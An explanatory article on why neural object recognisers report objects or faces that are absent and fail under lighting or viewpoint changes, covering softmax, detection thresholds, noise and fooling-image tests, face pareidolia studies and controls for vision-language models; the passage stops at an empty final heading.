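# False recognition and failures under lighting and viewpoint changes in neural object recognition

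## How an object recogniser works, and the two failures

An object recogniser is a trained neural network that identifies what is in an image. It may be a classifier that picks one label for a whole photograph, a detector that draws a box around each face, or a chatbot that answers questions about a picture. Recognisers are very accurate on ordinary photographs of common things, but two kinds of error persist. One is false recognition, in which the network detects an object or a face in an image that contains none. The other is failure to recognise a familiar object when the lighting or camera angle changes.

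In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested false recognition by showing three vision models a picture of a piece of wood whose grain looks like a smiling face and asking what kind of face it was. All three answered "Human", and two still did after the researchers had shuffled pieces of the picture until no face remained. Recognition can also fail when the viewpoint changes. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed five image classifiers a stretcher turned to an odd angle, and the classifiers preferred the label "matchstick".

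Those classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, but changes of viewpoint still cause errors in much newer models, at least in the related task of recognising places. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna identified the place in every trial that kept the original viewpoint, but in only 31% of trials after the viewpoint had changed, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Recognising a place is a different skill from naming an object, so this result is weak evidence about how well models recognise stretchers.

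### From an object to a grid of numbers

Both failures start with the image a camera produces. Light from the sun or a lamp scatters off a surface, and a small part of it passes through a lens onto a sensor. The sensor counts photons and the camera turns the counts into a grid of numbers, as the online textbook *FUNDAMENTALS of Photography* describes. The recogniser receives only that grid. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers.

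For a matte surface under one small lamp, the number at a pixel follows a simple rule:

$$I \propto \rho \, \frac{L \cos\theta}{r^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $L$ is the strength of the lamp, $r$ is the distance between lamp and surface, and $\theta$ is the angle by which the surface turns away from the lamp. The formula divides by $r^2$ because the same light spreads over a larger sphere the further it travels, as Brown explains in *Image Formation*.

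Suppose a white card reflects 80% of the light. Tilting it 60 degrees away from the lamp halves its brightness, and moving it to twice the distance cuts the remaining brightness to a quarter. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1, the same brightness as a nearly black card that reflects 10% of the light and faces the lamp from the original distance. Their pixels are identical, so a recogniser can tell the cards apart only from the rest of the image. Real scenes are harder because glossy surfaces add highlights that move with the camera, and light bounces from one object onto another. Colour is also unstable, because the light that reaches the camera depends on the lamp's spectrum as well as on the surface. One object can therefore look markedly different under two lamps. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable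 Lighting Variation*.

Moving the camera changes the numbers in another way. If the camera rolls about its line of sight, the picture rotates but still shows the same surfaces. If the camera moves around the object, or the object turns in depth, some surfaces disappear and others come into view. Photographs of a bus from the front and from above show almost none of the same surfaces.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) treat an image as the output of a renderer, a program that draws three-dimensional scenes. Its inputs are the object's shape, its surface texture, the background, the camera and the lighting. A recogniser has to give the same name whenever the shape and texture belong to the same kind of thing, whatever the other inputs are. The number of possible images is unlimited, and *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared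 to human* notes that the chance of one object casting the same image on the eye twice is close to zero. Storing known pictures and comparing them pixel by pixel would therefore not work.

### From numbers to a label

A deep neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the network produces the right labels, so nobody has to write rules for what a bus looks like. The developers then measure accuracy on photographs they kept out of training.

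The best-known collection for this purpose is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recount how the network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition after training on 1.2 million images. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Later networks brought that figure below 1%. These impressive results are for test photographs much like the training photographs.

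The last layer of a classifier produces one score per label, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ labels into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with only three labels, "school bus", "fire truck" and "snowplough", might give a photograph scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities must add up to one for any image.

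If the scores are instead −8, −9 and −10, the probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An image that matches all three labels badly can therefore produce the same probabilities as one that matches all three well, if the gaps between the scores are equal.

A standard ImageNet classifier has no label for "nothing here", which contributes to false recognition. Given a photograph of a blank wall, it still divides a total probability of one among 1,000 kinds of object. It could assign 0.001 to each, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to, because every training image has one of the 1,000 labels. A probability of 0.9 for "school bus" means that this label fits far better than the other 999, so the proportion of such images that actually contain a bus can differ from 90%.

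A low probability still gives some warning that a label may be wrong. When Alcorn and colleagues randomly rotated three-dimensional models of vehicles and street objects, the typical top probability from Inception-v3, a Google classifier from the mid-2010s, was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. But it also gave wrong labels with very high confidence, so a user who trusts every answer above some cut-off will accept some errors.

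### Kinds of recogniser

Convolutional networks such as AlexNet slide small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses over larger areas. Because the weights are shared, an object that moves within the image produces much the same responses at its new position. The design has no similar mechanism for handling an object that rotates in depth.

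Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's list with information from all the others, using weights that the network computes for each image, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer.

Face detectors search an image for faces and return a box and a confidence score for each candidate. The Viola-Jones detector of 2001 relied on simple contrasts between light and dark rectangles. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) uses RetinaFace, a convolutional network, as its example of a modern detector. Unlike the standard ImageNet classifier, a detector can return no result.

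Vision-language models take images and text together. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, score how well each of several candidate texts fits an image. Others, such as the GPT and Gemini models, write an answer word by word. A model that writes freely can report that a picture is empty, though the question may lead it to answer otherwise. The models in the wood-grain study had to choose among five categories. CLIP, as Chen and colleagues point out, returns whichever text matches best, however weak the match. Users can change the candidate texts, but CLIP still chooses only from the ones they supply.

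### False alarms and misses

A detector makes a false alarm when it reports an object that is absent, and a miss when it fails to report one that is present. It gives each candidate a score and reports only those that score above a threshold.

Imagine ten images, five with a face and five without. The detector scores the faces at 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and the best candidate in each of the other five images at 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

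| Threshold | Misses among 5 faces | False alarms among 5 faceless images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold gets all ten images right, because one faceless image scores higher than two of the faces. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, developers have to change the scores, so anyone who claims to have eliminated false alarms should also report the misses. How often the object appears also matters. A detector that wrongly reports a gun in one frame in 10,000 will raise 100 false alarms over a million frames that contain no guns.

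Two incidents in American schools in 2025 involved the same gun detector, made by Omnilert. In Baltimore County, the system flagged a 16-year-old's packet of crisps as a gun. Human reviewers found no threat, but the principal missed their message and contacted the school's police officer, and armed police handcuffed the boy (BBC News, *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*). In Nashville, the system raised no alarm when a pupil opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School. The school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, but Omnilert said its one camera in the cafeteria pointed elsewhere (WPLN News, *He survived the Antioch High shooting*).

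The reason a gun was missed determines which fixes could have worked. A distant gun covers few pixels and may get a low score, so a lower threshold might have caught it, but would also have caused more false alarms from crisp packets. If the gun was never in the picture, neither changing the threshold nor improving the network would have helped.

When a classifier must choose a label, a single mistake is both a miss and a false alarm. Labelling the turned stretcher "matchstick" is a miss for "stretcher" and a false alarm for "matchstick". It is not false recognition in the sense used here, because the image contained an object.

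### Invariance and unfamiliar images

The property that the stretcher test checks for is invariance. A recogniser $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$, such as a rotation or a change of lamp, if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

for every image $x$. Invariance alone is cheap: a program that labels every image "chair" has it perfectly. It is useful only together with accuracy, and only for transformations that leave the right answer alone. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9.

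Convolution gives ordinary networks tolerance for shifts in an object's position, but they have to learn other invariances from examples. Developers often help by randomly changing the brightness, contrast or hue of training images while keeping the label. Rotation in depth is harder to imitate because a photograph does not show the hidden side of the object. If every bus in the training set is upright, the training does not determine how the network will respond to a bus on its side.

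Such a photograph is out of distribution, meaning unlike the images on which the model was trained. An overturned bus may be out of distribution for one model but not for another with different training data, which makes models hard to compare. In the test with the stretcher, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right name for 97.7% of the turned objects, close to people's 98.9% with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues mention different training data as one possible reason. Google has not published the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model recognised objects from unfamiliar views or had been trained on similar ones.

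### Pareidolia, and why the word is only an analogy

People make false recognitions too. In pareidolia, they perceive a meaningful pattern, most often a face, in something that only resembles it, such as a cloud or an electrical outlet. It is common in healthy people, though Hamilton and colleagues note that early accounts treated it as a symptom of psychosis. According to *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, children have it by age three to five, and the evidence for other animals is mixed.

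In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) recorded the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains as they viewed 32 objects with an illusory face, 32 similar objects without one and 32 human faces. At first, the response to an illusory face resembled the response to a real face more than it resembled the response to the matching plain object. Within about 250 milliseconds, the brain was treating the illusory face as an ordinary object. Wardle and colleagues infer that the brain has a fast, broadly tuned face detector that catches nearly every face but also raises false alarms. In the terms of the table above, the detector has a low threshold. Unlike neural networks, people go on seeing the face in the outlet while knowing that nobody is there.

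The evidence is against assuming that the models in the wood-grain study saw illusory faces as people do. Dedicated face detectors rarely respond to such faces. RetinaFace returned a face for about 1% of the face-like regions that Chen and colleagues tested, and Hamilton and colleagues found that it rarely detected faces in such images even with relaxed thresholds. When a vision-language model answers "Human", the cause may be the face-like arrangement, the wording of the question, or a tendency to give that answer whatever the image.

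A response can depend on the image without depending on how its parts are arranged. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from face-selective cells in macaques and found that the cells responded to illusory faces mainly because of parts that looked like eyes. Human observers relied on the overall layout.

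*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, by Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), extends the term pareidolia to an effect further removed from human experience. The researchers fed white noise, an image of random pixels, to DINOv2 and DINOv3, two vision transformers that Meta trained without labels. Smooth patterns that were absent from the noise appeared across the patches in the networks' internal features. The researchers see a parallel with people, in that strong expectations outweigh weak evidence, but they describe the effect as different in kind from the perception of illusory faces. The features don't include labels, so the networks have not classified the noise as an object. The researchers attribute the patterns' persistence to a training task in which the network predicts the content of hidden patches. The patterns are faint in the older DINO, which Meta trained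 without that task.

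## Testing a recogniser on images that contain no object

A test for false recognition needs images for which any object name the recogniser gives is wrong. Random noise shows how a recogniser responds to inputs not designed to deceive it. Patterns optimised by a search program show whether the recogniser can be confidently wrong and how hard such errors are to find. Photographs of objects that resemble faces show whether a face detector responds to the same resemblances as people.

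Good results on one kind of image do not guarantee good results on another. Testing on noise is an average-case test, which measures the error rate over randomly drawn images. Searching for images that cause errors is a worst-case test, which can prove that errors exist but does not measure how often an ordinary user will meet them. A street camera is very unlikely to record an optimised pattern by accident, though an attacker could hold one up to it. The camera may well record a parked car whose headlights and grille look like a face.

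The tester must also decide what counts as an error. A classifier without a label for "nothing here" always names some object, so counting every top label would give it an error rate of 100% on noise. Researchers therefore count only answers above some confidence threshold, and the measured error rate depends on the threshold they choose.

### Random noise

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set the threshold at 0.5. They tested networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, with 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also gave 1,000 colour noise images to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Three of the networks were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of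 several weighted sums.

| Network | Training images | Noise images given a label above 0.5 | Mean confidence in those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout with softmax | Digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout with independent outputs | Digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | Digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | Digits | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

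These networks are outdated, but comparing them is still useful. The networks in the first two rows differ only in the last layer. Softmax has to divide a total probability of one among the ten digits, whereas independent outputs can all be low at once. Removing this forced choice cut the error rate from 98.35% to 68%, so the forced choice explains part of the failure but not most of it.

The errors were also spread very unevenly across classes. The digit network labelled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none of them "8". The CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its false positives "frog" and none of them "aeroplane", "car", "horse", "ship" or "truck", so a test for false aeroplanes alone would have found no errors.

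One weakness of the digit test is that its noise could not have come from a camera. MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, but about two-thirds of the values drawn from this distribution fall outside that range. Tests of a deployed system should use noise that its camera could produce.

Passing a noise test also means little if the developers trained the network on the same kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until its error rate on Gaussian noise was zero, with no loss of accuracy on real digits. The network still recognised digits in noise that they had adjusted slightly to raise its confidence.

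### Why confidence grows away from the training images

Goodfellow and colleagues blame these errors on networks being too linear. In a linear classifier, each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Ignoring any constant term, doubling every pixel value doubles every score, and therefore doubles the differences between scores, which determine the softmax probabilities. If the scores go from 5, 1 and 0 to 10, 2 and 0, the classifier's confidence in the top label rises from about 0.976 to about 0.9996, although the pattern in the image is the same.

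Many deep networks are linear in pieces. Their usual unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an image is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and the whole network then acts as one linear function plus a constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) restates this result. As the multiplier grows further, the gaps between scores normally keep growing and the top probability approaches one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks almost always give high confidence far from their training data.

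Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a real image can be from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence therefore cannot grow without limit on real images.

Linearity also causes problems within the permitted range, because small changes to an image's many numbers can add up to a large change in the score. For example, a linear score over the 150,528 numbers of a small colour image might have weights that are all either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. Choosing the directions to match the weights therefore changes the score nearly 400 times as much as random noise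 of the same size typically does. A network can pass a test with random noise even if a search can easily find images that fool it.

Radial basis function networks escape because they measure closeness. Each unit stores a typical example $\mu$ and responds according to the distance between it and the input $x$. In its simplest form the response is

$$p = e^{-\beta \lVert x-\mu \rVert^2}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the response fades. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Moving far enough in any direction lowers the confidence, so noise gets a low probability for every digit.

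A drawback of these units is that they tolerate very little change in the digits. The network's mean confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6%, and a network that is rarely confident about real digits is less likely to be confidently wrong about noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, every one that resisted deliberately altered images also made many errors on its own training set.

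The table supports the linear account, since softmax regression, a linear model, fails and the radial basis function network doesn't. But softmax regression makes far fewer errors than the deep maxout network. Something about the deep network causes more errors, perhaps only that its scores change more steeply.

### Searching for images that fool a network

A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a recogniser labels it with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. For each category, the algorithm stores the image that the network has scored highest so far. It picks a stored image at random, makes random changes to it and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored one in any category where it scores higher.

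The researchers ran this search with two kinds of image. In one, each pixel mutated independently, which produced images resembling television static. In the other, a small second network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tended to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns. LeNet, a digit classifier, classified both kinds as digits, with median confidence reaching 99.99% within 200 generations.

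AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, though 45 categories reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many scored 99.99%.

The patterns in the images were related to their labels. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search only needs to find features that separate a label from the other 999, so it doesn't have to produce a whole object. Many images repeated the same feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Some images also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, another classifier of the time, while guessing would have matched about 0.1%.

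Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers, and added a much simpler attack. It starts from a black image and repeatedly changes one randomly chosen colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, keeping the change only if the probability of the target category rises. The table shows the results after 50,000 tries per category.

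| Classifier | Median confidence in target | Categories fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 96.85% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 98.02% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | 99.61% | 100% | 3.62% |

All three classifiers labelled almost entirely black images as objects with high confidence. The newest of the three, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool. In the two convolutional networks, some categories received lower confidence, which brought AlexNet's mean down to 75.42%, well below its median.

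The repeat also showed that AlexNet had seemed fairly resistant to static in 2014 only because the search had stopped early. With about the original number of tries, 8,000 per category, AlexNet's median confidence on static images was 25.89%, close to the earlier figure. With 50,000 tries, it was 99.91%. Anyone who claims that a recogniser withstands fooling images should therefore report how many tries the attacker had.

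One remedy is to add fooling images to the training set under their own label. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet this way, the median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But 15 rounds of the same retraining did not protect the digit network. Gupta and colleagues had less success with AlexNet, where patterned images still reached 83.97%, down from 90.81%. This may be because they retrained only the last layer, which still received the same features. After retraining, their own attack again exceeded 97% on all three classifiers when allowed three times as many tries. A fair test of this remedy requires a new search against the retrained network, because testing on the old images only shows whether it has learned those particular patterns.

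Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the search. The program starts with a photograph that the network names correctly and alters it by at least a set distance, choosing changes that keep the network's answer the same. ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, kept the correct label with nearly full confidence however large the change. Five volunteers named 85% of the unaltered pictures. They named only 8% of the most heavily altered ones and chose "cannot tell" for 83% of them.

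The human figure at the largest change is based on only 12 judgements. A second network, VGG-11, still identified the object in 48.5% of the most altered images, compared with 14.5% after random noise of the same size, so the altered images still contained some trace of the object that people could not use. The worry for testers is that ResNet-18's confidence did not show that the image had been altered.

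These searches targeted classifiers that return a probability for every label. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Borji attacked vision-language models that write free-form answers, where an attacker often sees only text. Noise tests of these models also need a control with no image, because the models can confidently answer questions about pictures they were never given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) credits this finding to Asadi and colleagues.

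### Objects that look like faces

Objects that resemble faces are common outside laboratories, unlike optimised patterns. Hamilton and colleagues collected 5,000 photographs of such objects in a dataset called Faces in Things. They searched a web collection of 5.85 billion captioned images for phrases such as "accidental faces". This gave about 20,000 candidates, according to *AI pareidolia*, an account by the researchers' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL. The researchers removed images with real human or animal faces, and a single annotator drew a box around each illusory face.

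The boxes mark where one annotator saw a face, in pictures whose captions often mentioned one. The annotator judged 47% of the faces to be accidental. Some of the others were designed deliberately, such as eyes painted on a mug. Whether a detector is wrong to report such a face depends on what its user needs.

The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, built on the MobileNet and ResNet-50 networks. They measured average precision, which combines the share of marked faces that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. The maximum score is 100%. In this test, a report counts as correct if it draws a box around an illusory face, so a higher score means more false recognition of the kind people experience.

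The researchers then fine-tuned the detectors, training them further on new examples. The control group received more human faces. Other groups received animal faces from 334 species, illusory faces from the dataset, or a mixture of the two.

| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
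| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Ordinary face detectors detect far fewer illusory faces than people do, which is useful when the goal is to avoid false alarms. By contrast, in the study by Chen and colleagues, several vision-language models labelled such faces "Human" even where people saw an animal or a cartoon.

Training on animal faces raised the detectors' scores well above the control's, from 3.6% to 15.4% for ResNet-50 and from 9.8% to 16.7% for MobileNet. Hamilton and colleagues write that this closes around half of the gap to a detector trained on illusory faces. That is right for ResNet-50, which gained 11.8 of a possible 23.5 points, but MobileNet gained only 6.9 of 24.1, or 29%. Degrading the training images had much less effect. Fog, motion blur and random noise helped slightly, and most other distortions did not help at all.

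The researchers suggest that human pareidolia may come partly from an evolutionary need to notice animals. The experiment fits that idea, but it shows only that such training is enough to change two detectors. A company that extends its face detector to pets or livestock should still repeat its tests for false alarms, because the new training may make the detector also respond to handbags and electrical outlets.

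### When random images look like faces

People see faces in some clouds and stains but not in most. Hamilton and colleagues offer two mathematical models of when people see a face.

The Gaussian model treats a random image as a sum of fixed patterns, from broad patches of light and dark to fine stripes. A random number with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ sets the strength of each pattern. To look like a particular face, the image needs strength $a$ for that pattern, and the viewer tolerates departures from $a$ with variance $\gamma^2$. Averaging over all the strengths the image might have gives

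$$P(a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma^2+\gamma^2)}}\; e^{-a^2/\left(2(\sigma^2+\gamma^2)\right)}$$

To find the best variance, write $s = \sigma^2 + \gamma^2$ and take the logarithm, which is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s - a^2/(2s)$ plus a constant. Its slope is $-1/(2s) + a^2/(2s^2)$, which is zero when $s = a^2$. The best variance is therefore

$$\sigma^2 = a^2 - \gamma^2$$

or the squared target value minus the tolerance variance. If the tolerance variance is larger than the squared target, the best choice is no variation at all.

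Suppose the face needs a strength of 3 and the tolerance variance is 1. The best variance is 8, which gives $P = 0.081$. With a variance of 1, the pattern is nearly always too weak, and $P$ drops to 0.030. With a variance of 99, the pattern is usually far too strong or has the wrong sign, and $P$ is 0.038. These values are probability densities, so only their relative sizes matter.

A face appears only if every pattern has the right strength, so the model multiplies the probabilities for all of them. A face is most likely at a moderate level of detail, because an image with too few patterns lacks the detail to draw eyes and a mouth, while in an image with too many, some almost always have the wrong strength. The multiplication assumes that the patterns vary independently, which underestimates how often faces appear.

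The second model replaces the patterns with recognisable parts, such as eye-like and mouth-like marks, scattered at random over the image with an average of $\lambda$ marks of each type per region. The number of marks of a given type in a region follows a Poisson distribution, so a region contains none with probability $e^{-\lambda}$ and exactly one with probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$.

Suppose a face has $M$ parts, each with its own region. Each region must contain exactly one mark of the right type and none of the other $M-1$ types, which has probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda} \times e^{-(M-1)\lambda} = \lambda e^{-M\lambda}$. All $M$ regions must succeed together, so

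$$P = \lambda^M e^{-M^2\lambda}$$

The general formula printed in the paper leaves out one factor of $e^{-\lambda}$ for each region, but the version for four parts includes it. For two eyes, a nose and a mouth,

$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

$P$ is largest at $\lambda = 1/4$, where the slope of its logarithm, $4/\lambda - 16$, is zero. There $P$ is about 0.00007, or one image in 14,000. It falls to about 0.000003 at $\lambda = 0.05$, where the image has too few marks, and to about 0.0000001 at $\lambda = 1$, where it has too many.

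The position of the peak depends on details of the model. The formula counts a left eye and a right eye as different types of mark. If they were the same type, the exponent would be $-12\lambda$ and the peak would move to $1/3$. The model predicts a peak in either case, and Hamilton and colleagues tested that prediction.

Fourteen people viewed noise images at nine levels of detail, from soft blobs to fine grain, and reported how many faces, human or animal, they saw in each. As the detail became finer, the average count rose to a maximum at a medium level (a filter width of 16) and then fell. Everyone's count peaked at or near this level, including the counts of those who reported few faces. People still took time over the finest images, so they had probably not given up looking.

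The researchers gave the fine-tuned detectors 5,000 noise images and counted every detection with a confidence above 10%, a lenient threshold. Like people, the detectors reported the most faces at medium detail, and so did the much older Viola-Jones detector. The curves have similar shapes, but this does not mean that people and detectors picked out the same faces.

Noise with independent pixels, like that of Goodfellow and colleagues, contains as much fine detail as the image can hold, well past the level at which false face detections peak. A face detector could report no faces in such noise and still report them in less detailed noise, so a tester should vary the level of detail.

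### Which training makes a network respond as people do

If training on animal faces makes a detector respond to illusory faces, training on other objects might do the same. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained five copies of VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, on different tasks. One learned to name 423 kinds of object, another to identify 1,714 people, and a third to do both. The fourth named objects but had a single label for all faces, and the fifth identified people but had a single label for all objects.

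They compared the networks' responses to 96 pictures with Wardle and colleagues' brain recordings of volunteers viewing the same pictures. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how differently a network responded to the two pictures and how differently the volunteers' brains did, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlations peaked at 0.13 to 0.14 for the three networks that had learned to name objects, and at 0.07 and 0.08 for the other two.

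Gupta and Dobs expected the network trained on both faces and objects to match the brain best, but it did no better than the one trained only on objects. The correlations also include the pictures of real faces and ordinary objects, so they do not measure pareidolia alone.

In another test, the researchers covered parts of each illusory face to find which pixels contributed to the answer "face". On a scale from 0 to 1, the eye region scored 0.72 in the network with both skills and between 0.42 and 0.52 in the other four. People also rely heavily on the eyes. The title's claim of human-like pareidolia depends mainly on this result, which comes from 32 pictures and one network for each kind of training. The broader finding that networks that have learned only human faces respond least to illusory ones has better support, because it agrees with the animal experiment.

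Seeing faces may be one case of a broader tendency, since people also see animals in clouds. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) cut 50 photographs of the sky into 250 cloud segments and gave them to CLIP and to OneFormer, a network that outlines and names objects. Neither found an animal in any segment, which is a perfect score on a test for false recognition. However, CLIP can only avoid naming an animal if the list of candidate texts includes something else, such as "cloud".

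To predict what people would see, the researchers used an image generator to make the cloud in each segment look slightly more like each of nine animals. They predicted an animal if OneFormer could recognise it while the picture still closely resembled the original cloud. Only 60 of the 2,250 combinations of segment and animal met this test.

In a survey with 304 responses, people reported seeing no animal in the cloud 54% of the time. They saw the predicted animal in 10.7% of the cases where the method made a prediction, and any given animal it did not predict in 5.7%. The method therefore detects some of the resemblance, but most of its predictions did not match what a given viewer saw. After participants watched a short video in which the cloud turned into the predicted animal and back, the share who saw that animal rose from 10.7% to 30.3%. Because the videos showed people what to look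 for, the increase is evidence of suggestion, not better prediction.

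## Testing whether a vision-language model's answer comes from the image

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. If a user asks how many legs the dog in a photograph has, the model can answer "four" based on a general expectation that dogs have four legs. Researchers call this kind of expectation a language prior, because the model has learned much of it from text. If the dog does have four legs, nobody can tell from the answer whether the model counted them.

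A prior can also cause false recognition. For example, a prior that pictures show people can lead a model to report a person in a blank picture. Testers can check for this by removing the evidence for an answer from the picture and repeating the question. If the model gives the same answer as often as before, the evidence did not cause that answer.

### Removing the face

Chen and colleagues applied this method to 400 face-like regions from the Faces in Things photographs, all of which annotators had read as something other than a human face. They made three controls for each region. The first was a square of background from the same photograph. The second was the region cut into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles and shuffled, which kept the colours and textures but destroyed the arrangement. The third was a plain patch of the region's average colour.

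For each kind of picture, the researchers measured the Human rate $p$, the percentage that a model labelled "human" when the other options were "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". Their measure, pareidolic selectivity, is the rate on the face-like regions minus the rate on a control $c$:

$$\Delta_c = p_{\text{region}} - p_c$$

LLaVA-1.5, which answers in text, gave the label "human" to 59.0% of the regions and 25.0% of the shuffled versions. Its selectivity is the difference, 34.0 percentage points. A model whose answers did not depend on the arrangement would score about zero. A negative score means that destroying the face made the label more common.

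| Model | Region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour | Region minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% | +34.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | +4.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% | −7.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | −43.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% | −67.2 |

Qwen2-VL labelled every plain patch "human", so its answers on the regions are no evidence that it detected a face. Without the plain patches as a control, it would have looked like LLaVA-1.5, because the two models gave similar answers on the regions and both labelled every photograph of a real face "human". The smaller CLIP model labelled shuffled tiles "human" more often than it did real faces (86.0% against 70.6%).

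SmolVLM's selectivity was low because it rarely answered "human", and selectivity can never exceed the rate on the regions. When it did answer "human", the face was nearly always intact, so the low score does not mean that it ignored the arrangement. A model with high selectivity can still be wrong. LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the arrangement, but it answered "human" for 45% of the faces that people read as animals.

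The results also depend on how the prompt describes the categories. The figures above come from a prompt that described them as kinds of face, such as "a human face". When the prompt gave only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11.0% of the regions and 12.0% of the plain patches "human". With a third prompt, which noted that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, it labelled 96.2% of the regions and all of the plain patches "human". Under only one of the three wordings did it label the regions "human" more often than each of the three controls.

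CLIP changed in the opposite direction. Its only text for "other" had been "none of the above", which doesn't describe anything a picture could resemble. The researchers then used four texts per category and described "other" with phrases such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". With the same pictures and an unchanged network, the smaller model's selectivity rose from −67.2 to +14.2.

These models are small (the largest, LLaVA-1.5, has 7 billion parameters), and most date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform, but the method requires only a model's answers, so anyone can repeat it on a newer model.

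### Removing the whole picture

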